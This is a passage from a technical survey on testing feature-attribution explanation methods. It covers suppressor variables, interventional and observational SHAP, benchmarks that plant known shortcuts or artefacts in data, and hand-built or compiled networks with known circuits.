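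The XOR problem exposes a gap in the association property. In both classes, each shape is positive half the time and negative half the time, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues correctly count the pixels of both shapes as important, since the label depends on them, but they describe this as equivalent to the association definition, which is not true for XOR. A method that strictly followed the property could not mark either shape as important, just as it could not mark $X_2$ in Example A.

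### Is it an error to give importance to a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue that highlighting a suppressor in an explanation is a problem, because people use explanations to draw conclusions about the label. A radiologist who sees a suppressor highlighted may reject a sound model. A patient may hear that changing a measurement would improve their prediction, even though it would not affect the disease. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex can't tell from this whether the model favours one sex or is removing a sex difference from another feature.

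But an explanation of Example A that leaves out $X_2$ is unfaithful to the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the argument for this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values the algorithm receives. These inputs cause the output, they argue, whatever the causal relations between the true features. To measure an input's importance, one should therefore change that input and leave the others unchanged.

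Example B shows why this separation matters. Suppose $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, so $X_1 = -2$ and the model returns 1.

If someone changes $X_2$ to 4 at the model's input, $X_1$ stays at −2 and the output rises to 2. If $X_2$ changes to 4 in the world, $X_1$ falls to −3, because $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and the output is still 1. The true label stays the same in both cases. So changing $X_2$ affects the output only when the change is made directly to the model's input.

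A clerk may type the wrong value for $X_2$, or the sensor that measures it may break, and the model will then make mistakes that an explanation without $X_2$ couldn't account for. But when both inputs in Example B are recorded correctly, they always add up to $+1$ or $-1$, so the model never receives −2 and 4 together. Wilming and colleagues object that tests on such inputs give limited insight into how a model behaves in its intended use.

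In Example A, though, the model's dependence on $X_2$ can lower its accuracy even when no equipment is broken. If the model moves to a hospital where the two noise terms are uncorrelated, its accuracy falls from 95% to about 78%, and if their correlation is −0.8 instead of 0.8, it falls to about 72%. A model that used only $X_1$ would stay at 84% in both cases. Anyone deciding whether to move the model needs to know that it uses $X_2$, even though $X_2$ carries no information about the label.

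Janzing and colleagues also offer experimental evidence, but their experiment, like the linear benchmark, assumes the definition of importance it is used to support. They trained linear models on smartphone activity data and compared interventional and observational SHAP with what they took to be the correct attribution, each weight times the feature's distance from its mean. That is also the formula for interventional SHAP on a linear model, so interventional SHAP was bound to match it more closely.

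### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues tried to settle a version of this dispute by recommending interventional SHAP for people who want attributions "true to the model" and observational SHAP for people who want them "true to the data".

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses loan decisions to argue for explanations that follow the model. It trains a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default, ranks each applicant's features with both versions of SHAP, and sets the top features to their average values one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowers the predicted risk much faster. This is nearly guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score equals the drop in the log-odds of default when that feature is set to its average. The interventional ranking is still the right one for an applicant who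 wants to know what would change the lender's decision, but it does not show whether the same changes would make the applicant more likely to repay.

For the data, Chen and colleagues rely on the gene experiment described earlier. Observational SHAP did better there because it spread credit across correlated genes, but they found a similar benefit from training an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features. Interventional SHAP recovered more of the causal genes with the elastic net than with the sparse model. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the observational calculation had taken six hours.

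However, an explanation that is true to the data in this sense can still violate the association property. In Example A, observational SHAP gave $X_2$ a score of 0.31, about twice the score of $X_1$. The gene experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem. Chen and colleagues computed the labels from the measured gene values and added noise only to the labels, so the causal genes contained no measurement noise for another gene to cancel.

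Others have rejected the division or drawn it differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational values for risk management, because interventional ones test the model on combinations that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large scores. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) rejects the distinction between the model's inputs and features in the world. In its method, fixing one feature also changes the features which that feature causes. It also describes an earlier variant, asymmetric Shapley values, which reveals causes before their effects instead of averaging over every order.

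We can compare these choices on the case from Example B, where $X_1 = -2$, $X_2 = 3$ and the output is 1, assuming that $X_2$ has a mean of zero and is a cause of $X_1$.

| Method | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | −2 | 3 |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 |

Only the asymmetric version assigns the suppressor zero credit. It reveals $X_2$ first, which leaves the expected output at zero, and then credits $X_1$ with the whole rise to 1. Using it requires knowing which features cause which. The designer of a synthetic dataset can easily know this, but a hospital seldom can. It also doesn't help with Example A if the two noise terms have a common source, because then neither feature causes the other and there is no causal order to impose.

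### Debugging and discovery

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that no definition of relevance is correct for every purpose. They define several ways for a feature to be irrelevant and work out when these coincide. The table applies five of their definitions to $X_2$ in Example A, to one input of an XOR rule (with two independent inputs, each on half the time), and to the timestamp. It assumes an accurate model in the first two cases and the timestamp model in the third.

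| A feature is relevant if | $X_2$ in Example A | One input of XOR | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it at the input can change the model's output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On its own, it is associated with the label | No | No | Yes |
| It is associated with the label once the other features are known | Yes | Yes | No |
| The best possible predictions get worse without it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing it in the world changes how often each label occurs | No | No | No |

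The columns for the suppressor and the XOR input are identical, although the labelling rule depends only on the XOR input. The last row doesn't show this difference because it averages over the other XOR input. In any single case, flipping one XOR input flips the label, while changing a suppressor never does. A designer who knows the labelling rule should therefore take the reference answer from the rule rather than from a test of association.

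For debugging, the first row applies, and the reference has to come from the model's rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends interventional values for this purpose. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but they consider it insufficient without the data the model learned from. With the blood marker, for example, an engineer who sees only that the model uses sex might delete that input, and the model would then confuse sick women with healthy men. A sensible next step is to check whether the highlighted feature is associated with the label. If it is, as with the timestamp, it may be a shortcut. If it isn't, it may be a suppressor, and the engineer should find out whether the noise it cancels behaves the same way wherever the model will be used.

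For scientific discovery, the reference should be the labelling rule, and an explanation that marks a suppressor is misleading. A biologist who ranks genes by interventional or observational SHAP could spend months on a gene that only corrects the measurement of another. Methods like Pattern avoid this in linear data, and Haufe and colleagues report that two recent extensions to non-linear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, have improved results on benchmarks. Wilming and colleagues also suggest keeping only the features that a conventional method marks and that are associated with the label. In Example A this correctly leaves $X_1$. But the same filter would discard both inputs of an XOR rule, and researchers hope explanation methods will help them find unknown interactions between genes. To find genes that matter only in combination, a biologist would have to test combinations of genes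 for association with the disease, then change those genes in an experiment to rule out suppressors.

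## Testing explanation methods on datasets altered to force a known rule

Testing an explanation method against a known rule requires a model that follows the rule, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee one. Several groups have therefore altered real datasets so that a model can become accurate only by using a feature they chose. If the explanation of an accurate model misses that feature, the explanation method is at fault. This inference fails if the model can become accurate some other way, and early attempts didn't always rule that out.

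### Early attempts

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images of each object-scene pair, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so the object and scene gave no information about each other.

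The object network correctly labelled 91.1% of the complete images and 93.1% of images in which grey replaced the scene. Without the object, its accuracy was 9.7%, no better than guessing. The scene network's accuracy was 94.0% on complete images, 95.5% on scenes without the objects and 9.8% on objects against grey. An attribution method should therefore give the object much more importance for the object network than for the scene network. Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, while Guided Backprop tended to give similar heatmaps for both networks.

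Yang and Kim also made dog-shaped patches that left a scene network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of images, every method except Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the region much more importance once the patch was added.

In another experiment, the object did predict the scene. When only the bamboo forests contained a pasted dog, removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene contained dogs, removing them cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Yang and Kim expected a good method to give the dog more importance for the first network than for the second. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can ignore a dog that perfectly predicts the scene, because the scenery also predicts it. Without the dog, the first network could still recognise most of the forests by their scenery. The drop in its accuracy suggests that it used the dog to some extent,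 but doesn't establish how much importance a correct heatmap should give the dog.

The same problem is more serious in the test with dogs and birds described earlier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, and their network scored 97% on the backgrounds alone. But Zhou and colleagues showed that the animals alone were also enough, so the data had not forced the network to use the background.

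Another problem was that the scores depended on the choice of reference. Thirteen of the 15 attribution methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for visual similarity to a reference that gave all the importance to the background, and the other two scored below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues then used a second reference, which weighted the background by each method's own heatmap of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this reference, and VarGrad, a variant of gradient saliency, rose from 0.075 to 0.98. A high score on the second reference mostly means that a method produces a similar heatmap for the background with and without an animal in front of it.

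### Making the original features useless

Zhou and colleagues close off the alternative by spoiling the labels. Applied to X-rays, their procedure has four steps:

1. For each scan, keep the label with probability $r$ and otherwise flip it.
2. Insert a feature that depends on the new label, for example by stamping every scan now labelled "cancer" and no others.
3. Train a network on the altered scans, and measure its accuracy on test scans altered in the same way.
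4. If the accuracy is higher than the original features allow, measure how much of each heatmap's importance falls on the part of the image that the alteration can affect.

The lesion now predicts only the old label, which matches the new one with probability $r$. A network that detects lesions perfectly will be right a fraction $r$ of the time if it reports what it finds, and $1-r$ of the time if it reports the opposite. So without the stamp, its expected accuracy is at most

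$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$, only the stamp, not the lesion, predicts the label. The resulting network would not be clinically useful, but researchers can use it to test whether an attribution method finds a stamp that the network relies on.

A network could exceed the bound by luck on a small test set. If it never uses the stamp, the probability that it gets at least a share $p$ of $N$ test scans right is at most

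$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.6$ and the network labels 70% of 200 test scans correctly. If its expected accuracy were 60%, the chance of getting 140 or more right would be about 0.2%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 test scans, the chance of getting 14 or more right would be 25%.

This check rules out networks that never use the stamp, but not those that use it only occasionally. A network that followed the lesion on three quarters of scans and the stamp on the rest would also score 70%, because $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.7$. A faithful heatmap would then mark the lesion on most scans. The main experiments avoid this by setting $r = 0.5$ and scoring only networks with above 95% accuracy.

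Zhou and colleagues score heatmaps using the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the possible alterations could change, whatever the image's label. If a watermark can appear anywhere in a rectangle, the whole rectangle counts. Suppose every positive image has a watermark at the top and every negative image has one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, so a heatmap that marks this space may be right. They criticise both earlier benchmarks for omitting this possibility.

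### Heatmaps, attention and rationales

For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained networks to tell similar species apart. They used five alterations: blurring the edges of the photograph, dimming its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe and adding a watermark. They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, and 70% passed the accuracy threshold.

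Zhou and colleagues expected almost all of a heatmap's importance to fall inside the joint effective region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of importance inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Random heatmaps would score about 40%, so SHAP was roughly halfway between random and perfect. The methods were usually better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. SHAP also gave a watermark more importance when its text was larger, although people need the most help finding artefacts that are hard to see.

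They also raised $r$ above 0.5, which lets a network use both the alteration and the bird. To set a minimum share for the altered region, they divided the network's accuracy between the two with the same formula that SHAP uses for outputs. A perfect network scores 0.5 with no information, 1 with the region alone, 1 with everything and at most $r$ with the original features alone. The region's share of the total gain is then at least

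$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-0.5) + (1-r)\right]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r,$$

or 90% when $r = 0.6$. Many heatmaps gave the region less than this. That is weaker evidence of error than the results at $r = 0.5$, because the formula divides accuracy over a whole dataset while a heatmap explains a single output.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, the weights some text networks use to combine information from different words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

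A likely reason is that the network computes each word's vector from the surrounding text before applying the attention weights, so it can get information about an article through the weight on a neighbouring word. Retraining also changed the weights. In a version where only the articles in the first half of each review followed the label, one network put almost all its attention on those articles, but this pattern didn't persist over ten more training runs.

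Rationale models did better. They have one component that selects words and another that classifies the review from the selected words alone. When all the articles followed the label, nearly all of these models selected articles about as well as possible. When only half the articles did, the models still selected almost only articles, including some that didn't follow the label. A reader would wrongly conclude that those articles had influenced the prediction.

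### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, leave most of the data as it was and teach the model a shortcut alongside the original task. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single token (a word or part of a word) that determines the label.
2. Add examples with the shortcut to a real training set, labelling them by the shortcut whatever the text says, and make a test set in which every example contains it.
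3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the model trained on mixed data gets close to 100% on the shortcut test set while the control model gets about 50%.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens by importance.
6. Measure how highly it ranks the shortcut tokens.

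The control models all scored 50% on the shortcut test set, which shows that nothing in it other than the shortcut predicts the label. The models trained on mixed data averaged over 99.9%. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the protocol matters because it provides a reference for what the model relies on, which words marked by human annotators can't do.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one of two invented tokens determines the label. In the second, the invented token counts only if a further special token is also present. In the third, both invented tokens are present and their order determines the label. BERT and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, each learned all three. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut in short film reviews, counting the top token for the single-token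 shortcut and the top two for the others.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: with context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: with context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length finds the shortcut tokens nearly perfectly on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Multiplying the gradient by the input works better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its skip connections.

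Results also depend on how a method turns a token's gradient, which is a vector, into a single score. Using the average of the vector's entries instead of its length lowers the result for BERT's single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. All these figures come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

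*Data staining* changes the labels in a dataset but not the inputs. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) chose two words at random and gave every review that contained them the less common label. They continued only if the trained model agreed with this rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews. A simple method that removes words one at a time usually found the two words more often than LIME or SHAP did, though not when the model was a decision tree.

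A model might learn a substitute for the chosen word instead of the word itself. Sippy and colleagues average over many random choices of words so that no explanation method suffers more than another, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose every chosen word has a perfect substitute, and the model uses each word in the pair half the time. A faithful method would name the chosen word half the time, and so would a method that picked one of the two at random.

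### Can pixels outside the altered region matter?

Zhou and colleagues write that features outside the joint effective region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance". At $r = 0.5$, those features don't predict the label on their own, but they can still help a network detect the alteration.

In the example of the dimmed photographs, suppose that brightness is measured from 0 to 1, that a photograph's natural brightness is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and that the alteration darkens the centre of positive images by 0.2. A centre with brightness 0.4 could then belong to a bright photograph that was dimmed or a darker one that was not. The best cut-off on the centre alone gives an accuracy of 75%. The surroundings alone give 50%, but they act as a suppressor variable. Subtracting the centre's brightness from theirs gives 0.2 for every dimmed photograph and 0 for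 every other, so a network that compares the two is always right.

This network weights the centre and the surroundings equally, so a faithful gradient heatmap would put half its importance outside the altered region. It would score 50% on Zhou and colleagues' measure, which treats importance outside that region as error.

Their real alteration darkens the photograph gradually towards the centre, and a network might recognise that pattern without looking further out. But for the other alterations, a network could compare the altered area with the rest of the photograph. A sharp centre helps it detect that blurred edges are artificial, and a filter that detects the border of a recoloured stripe uses pixels on both sides. A watermark is a cleaner test because its letters are recognisable whatever surrounds them.

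High accuracy therefore guarantees that the network uses something inside the region. A heatmap that assigns no importance to the region is wrong, but one that assigns it 69% could be partly wrong or entirely faithful. To find out, a tester could move the altered region onto other photographs and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the tester has much better reason to expect all the importance to fall inside the region.

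*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a similar design, with images of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds, and the same mix of backgrounds for every shape. It makes the more cautious claim that one can "reasonably assume" that the model uses the regions in the reference answer. The model may still not use the whole shape, since a network could recognise a filled triangle from one corner and a little of the interior.

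### Does a two-token rule force a model to use both tokens?

Bastings and colleagues' order shortcut uses two invented tokens, A and B. A review is negative if A comes first and positive if B comes first. Every review in the shortcut test set contains both tokens, so a model can get 100% accuracy by finding the first and ignoring the other. Bastings and colleagues note that the first token "gives away" the label. In the shortcut with a context token, a model can likewise ignore the context token, because it is present in every test example.

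The training data discourage the model from relying on a single token. Bastings and colleagues inserted one of the two tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so a model that reacted to one token alone would make mistakes on them. But neither of their verification test sets contains such reviews. The model could have learned to use one token and memorised the exceptions.

If the LSTM relied on only one of the two tokens, a faithful explanation would mark only that token and score about 0.5, close to gradient length's score. Two other results make this less likely. LIME, which masks tokens, scores 0.85 on the LSTM, so it must have ranked both tokens at the top in at least 70% of reviews. Gradient length also scores only 0.37 on the LSTM for a dataset of toxic comments, where there is only one token to find. Deleting the second token would be a more direct check, since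 a model that relies on both should go back to classifying the review by its other words.

The guarantee for a single token is much stronger. The model labels ordinary reviews by their content, but when the planted token is present, it assigns the token's label even if the content supports the opposite one, so it must be responding to the token.

### Artefacts that nobody anticipated

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their explanation method on models that are sure to use a known feature before applying it to the model they care about. Such a test covers only the features that someone thinks to plant. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that the results might not transfer to real debugging, where people don't know what they are looking for.

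Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this case on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They made one class predictable from an artefact, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check what each model had learned, they added the artefact to inputs that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model spurious if this switched its answer to the artefact's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class. This check measures reliance on the artefact directly, so it avoids the assumption that undermined the test with dogs and birds.

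The next table gives the visual similarity between heatmaps of tagged images and a reference that marks only the tag. Unrelated random images would have a similarity close to zero.

| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
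| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, barely distinguishes the normal dog model from the spurious one. Plain gradients match the tag better for the normal model than for the spurious one. All four methods do poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

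Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared heatmaps of untagged images from spurious and normal models, reasoning that very similar heatmaps would give no warning. They conclude that none of the methods gave a warning. Their hand X-ray results support this for Guided Backprop, which had a similarity of 0.75, but the other methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak similarity. The difference may still be useless as a warning, since heatmaps from two normal models might differ just as much. Comparing normal models with each other would have tested this.

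The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of two groups knew about possible artefacts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user specifies, and some saw the training images with the most influence on the prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median answers.

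| Shown to participants | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the median rating in this group from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from deploying the model. In the 2020 study, 54 people rated a model that relied on backgrounds, and the median ratings were 2 for gradients and SmoothGrad and 3 for integrated gradients. Some participants still recommended the model, even though most said the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected.

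Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain information that people can't see. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier on integrated gradients heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could tell the remaining 30 of each kind apart. On one dataset it was right at least 98.7% of the time, and it did almost as well on images that had no artefact and came from classes the artefact didn't predict. On the other dataset its accuracy was 72% to 83% overall and 59% to 69% on images of that kind.

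This shows that the artefact leaves traces in the heatmaps, but Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on heatmaps from models with the same artefact they tested it on, so the artefact was not unknown to it. A developer who could assemble such a training set would already know what to look for. It would be more informative to train the classifier on heatmaps from models that rely on a coloured square and test it on heatmaps from models that rely on a stripe.

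Several recent tests also plant a known artefact. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, then puts the patch on pictures of ships to see whether the model classifies them as dogs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) gives each class its own coloured block and trains 11 classifiers, with the block in a larger share of images each time. The importance its method assigns to real concepts correlated with an accuracy-based measure of each classifier's reliance, at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This is good evidence that the scores respond to reliance, but a developer with a single model has no series of classifiers to compare it with.

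Other recent methods try to find the artefact without being told what it is. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and have people review them. This exposed a model that used laughter to predict applause. The reviewers don't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but they do have to recognise it among the sounds. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how three models rank the regions of an image, and also requires no prior labelling of the shortcut.

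*UNMASK* (2026) first searches a text dataset for attributes associated with the label, then tests which of them the classifier uses.

Some artefacts have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations. If the cancer centre's machine tilted every scan by a few degrees, a network could learn to detect the tilt from the edges of the ribs and lungs. Its heatmap would mark the patient's chest, so a radiologist would have little reason to suspect that the network was relying on a tilt introduced by the machine.

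## Testing explanation methods on classifiers with a built-in or measured rule

Researchers who train a model on an altered dataset still have to infer the model's rule from its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that this inference can be wrong. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label, then trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on them using only the objects at the edge.

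Researchers can avoid the inference by building a classifier whose rule they already know, or by training one and measuring how changing the input affects its output.

### Readable classifiers

A classifier's rule is easiest to know when the model is simple enough to read. Riccardo Guidotti proposed two such classifiers in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021), and the software library teex includes a version of each. One is a decision tree, which classifies an input by putting it through a series of tests. The tests on that input's path form the reference explanation. An example in teex's *Generating data with available g.t. decision rule explanations* ("g.t." stands for ground truth) has the features a = 1.26, b = 1.38 and c = 0.41. The tree assigns it to class 0 because c is above 0.111, a is above −0.015 and b is between 0.901 and 2.31.

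The steps a decision tree took are known, but they can include features that don't affect the output. Suppose a tree first splits patients by age and then checks for a lesion in both branches. Every path includes age, although age never changes the diagnosis. An explanation that marked only the lesion would lose points for omitting age, even though it included everything the output depends on.

Guidotti's other classifier starts from a randomly generated mathematical expression, and the reference explanation is the expression's derivative near the input. In teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, the software then rescales each feature's scores across the inputs it is explaining. A score of 1 therefore means the feature matters more for this input than for the others, not that it matters more than other features. One input in the documentation has reference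 scores of 1, 1, 0.19 and −0.30 in a dataset of 100, but 1, 1, 1 and 1 when the software explains it alone. A benchmark would do better to use the derivatives before rescaling.

DFKI lists linear models and sums of one-feature functions among the other readable options. Guidotti's classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs, as Miró-Nicolau, Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge. They can't test Grad-CAM, for instance, because it needs the internal layers of a neural network.

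### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues get round this limit by setting the weights of an image network by hand. Their network labels an image by its most common foreground colour. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the network uses only additions and the standard operation $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Its first building block checks whether a number is greater than $i$:

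$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

For whole numbers this is 1 if $x > i$ and 0 otherwise. Two such checks identify one particular number $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

With $N = 127$, an input of 127 passes the check for "greater than 126" but not the one for "greater than 127", so the result is 1. An input of 128 passes both, and they cancel. Three of these detectors then recognise a colour $(R, G, B)$:

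$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

One shade of orange has the values (255, 127, 0). A pixel of this shade gives $1+1+1-2 = 1$, and a pixel with any value wrong gives 0. Later layers add up the results for each colour, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities.

For an image with three orange pixels, two blue pixels and a plain background, the probability of "orange" is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 0.73. Painting over one orange pixel with the background colour lowers it to 0.50, and painting over one blue pixel instead raises it to 0.88. The reference explanation for "orange" therefore gives all the orange pixels the same positive importance, all the blue pixels the same negative importance, and the background none.

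Zhang and colleagues score each heatmap on precision, the share of its importance that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, which measures how fully it covers them. A method passes if the combined score, called F1, reaches 0.5. The result often depended on the settings:

- Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which is nearly black. So did occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the change in output.
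- LIME failed with one algorithm for dividing the image into patches and passed with two others.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. It failed when they scored positive or negative importance separately, so it found the relevant pixels but often couldn't tell which counted for the answer and which against.

The baseline matters because integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the baseline matches the background exactly, every background pixel scores zero. With a black baseline, the background can receive credit if the network reacts to the colours between black and the background colour, (20, 20, 20).

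Zhang and colleagues can control how the network reacts to such colours. In one version, unknown colours have no effect, while in another they activate extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, which imitates a trained network receiving unfamiliar input. The researchers used this control to check three common perturbation tests of faithfulness. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N compares the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ordering of the attribution methods and the ordering based on the known rule.

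| Perturbation test | Unknown colours have no effect | Unknown colours disturb the output |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made all three tests less reliable and made insertion useless. It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly the unknown colours disturb this network.

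The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about the scale of a small standard image classifier, but Zhang and colleagues accept that it doesn't fully resemble a trained one. Trained networks seldom place their inputs exactly where the slope is undefined, but this one does, which matters a good deal for gradient methods. The orange detector's output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the green value rises through 126, 127 and 128, so an orange pixel sits at the tip of a spike. Software that treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero will report that more green raises the output, even though one more unit of green would switch the detector off. A method's failure on this network could therefore come from the spikes. It would still disprove the claim that the method works on every network of this kind, which is all Zhang and colleagues' test is meant to do.

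### Building a known circuit into a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps a network carries out, not just the inputs that matter, and they call the internal parts that perform a task a circuit. Checking a proposed circuit requires a network whose true circuit is known. *Tracr* (2023) provides one by compiling human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The paper says that real transformers are more expressive and efficient than compiled ones, and that Tracr will probably never compile a full language model.

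Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are also unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero. A circuit-finding method could do well on them just by selecting the active parts. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained transformers that look more like ordinary ones to follow the same programs.

Their training relies on swapping internal values between inputs. One of their programs completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". It finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one, Mary. During training, the part of the network that finds the repeated name is given the values it would have for a sentence that repeats Mary instead. A network that follows the program should then answer "John", and training penalises any other answer.

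Swapping only the parts that belong to the program leaves a loophole. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$, and one of its three parts does so, while a second adds $x$ and a third subtracts it. The output is always correct, and swapping the first part's value has exactly the intended effect, yet the other two parts also influence the output. Gupta and colleagues close the loophole by swapping the values of the unassigned parts too, and penalising any change in the answer. Apart from weighting and the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training minimises

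$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; L_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \;+\; \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; L_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the program and $L$ is the network. Both run on input $b$, whose correct output is $y_b$. The arrow means that a value comes from another input $s$. $V$ is a step of the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network assigned to that step, and $U$ is a part of the network with no assigned step. The 16 main networks were trained until they passed every swap of both kinds on validation data.

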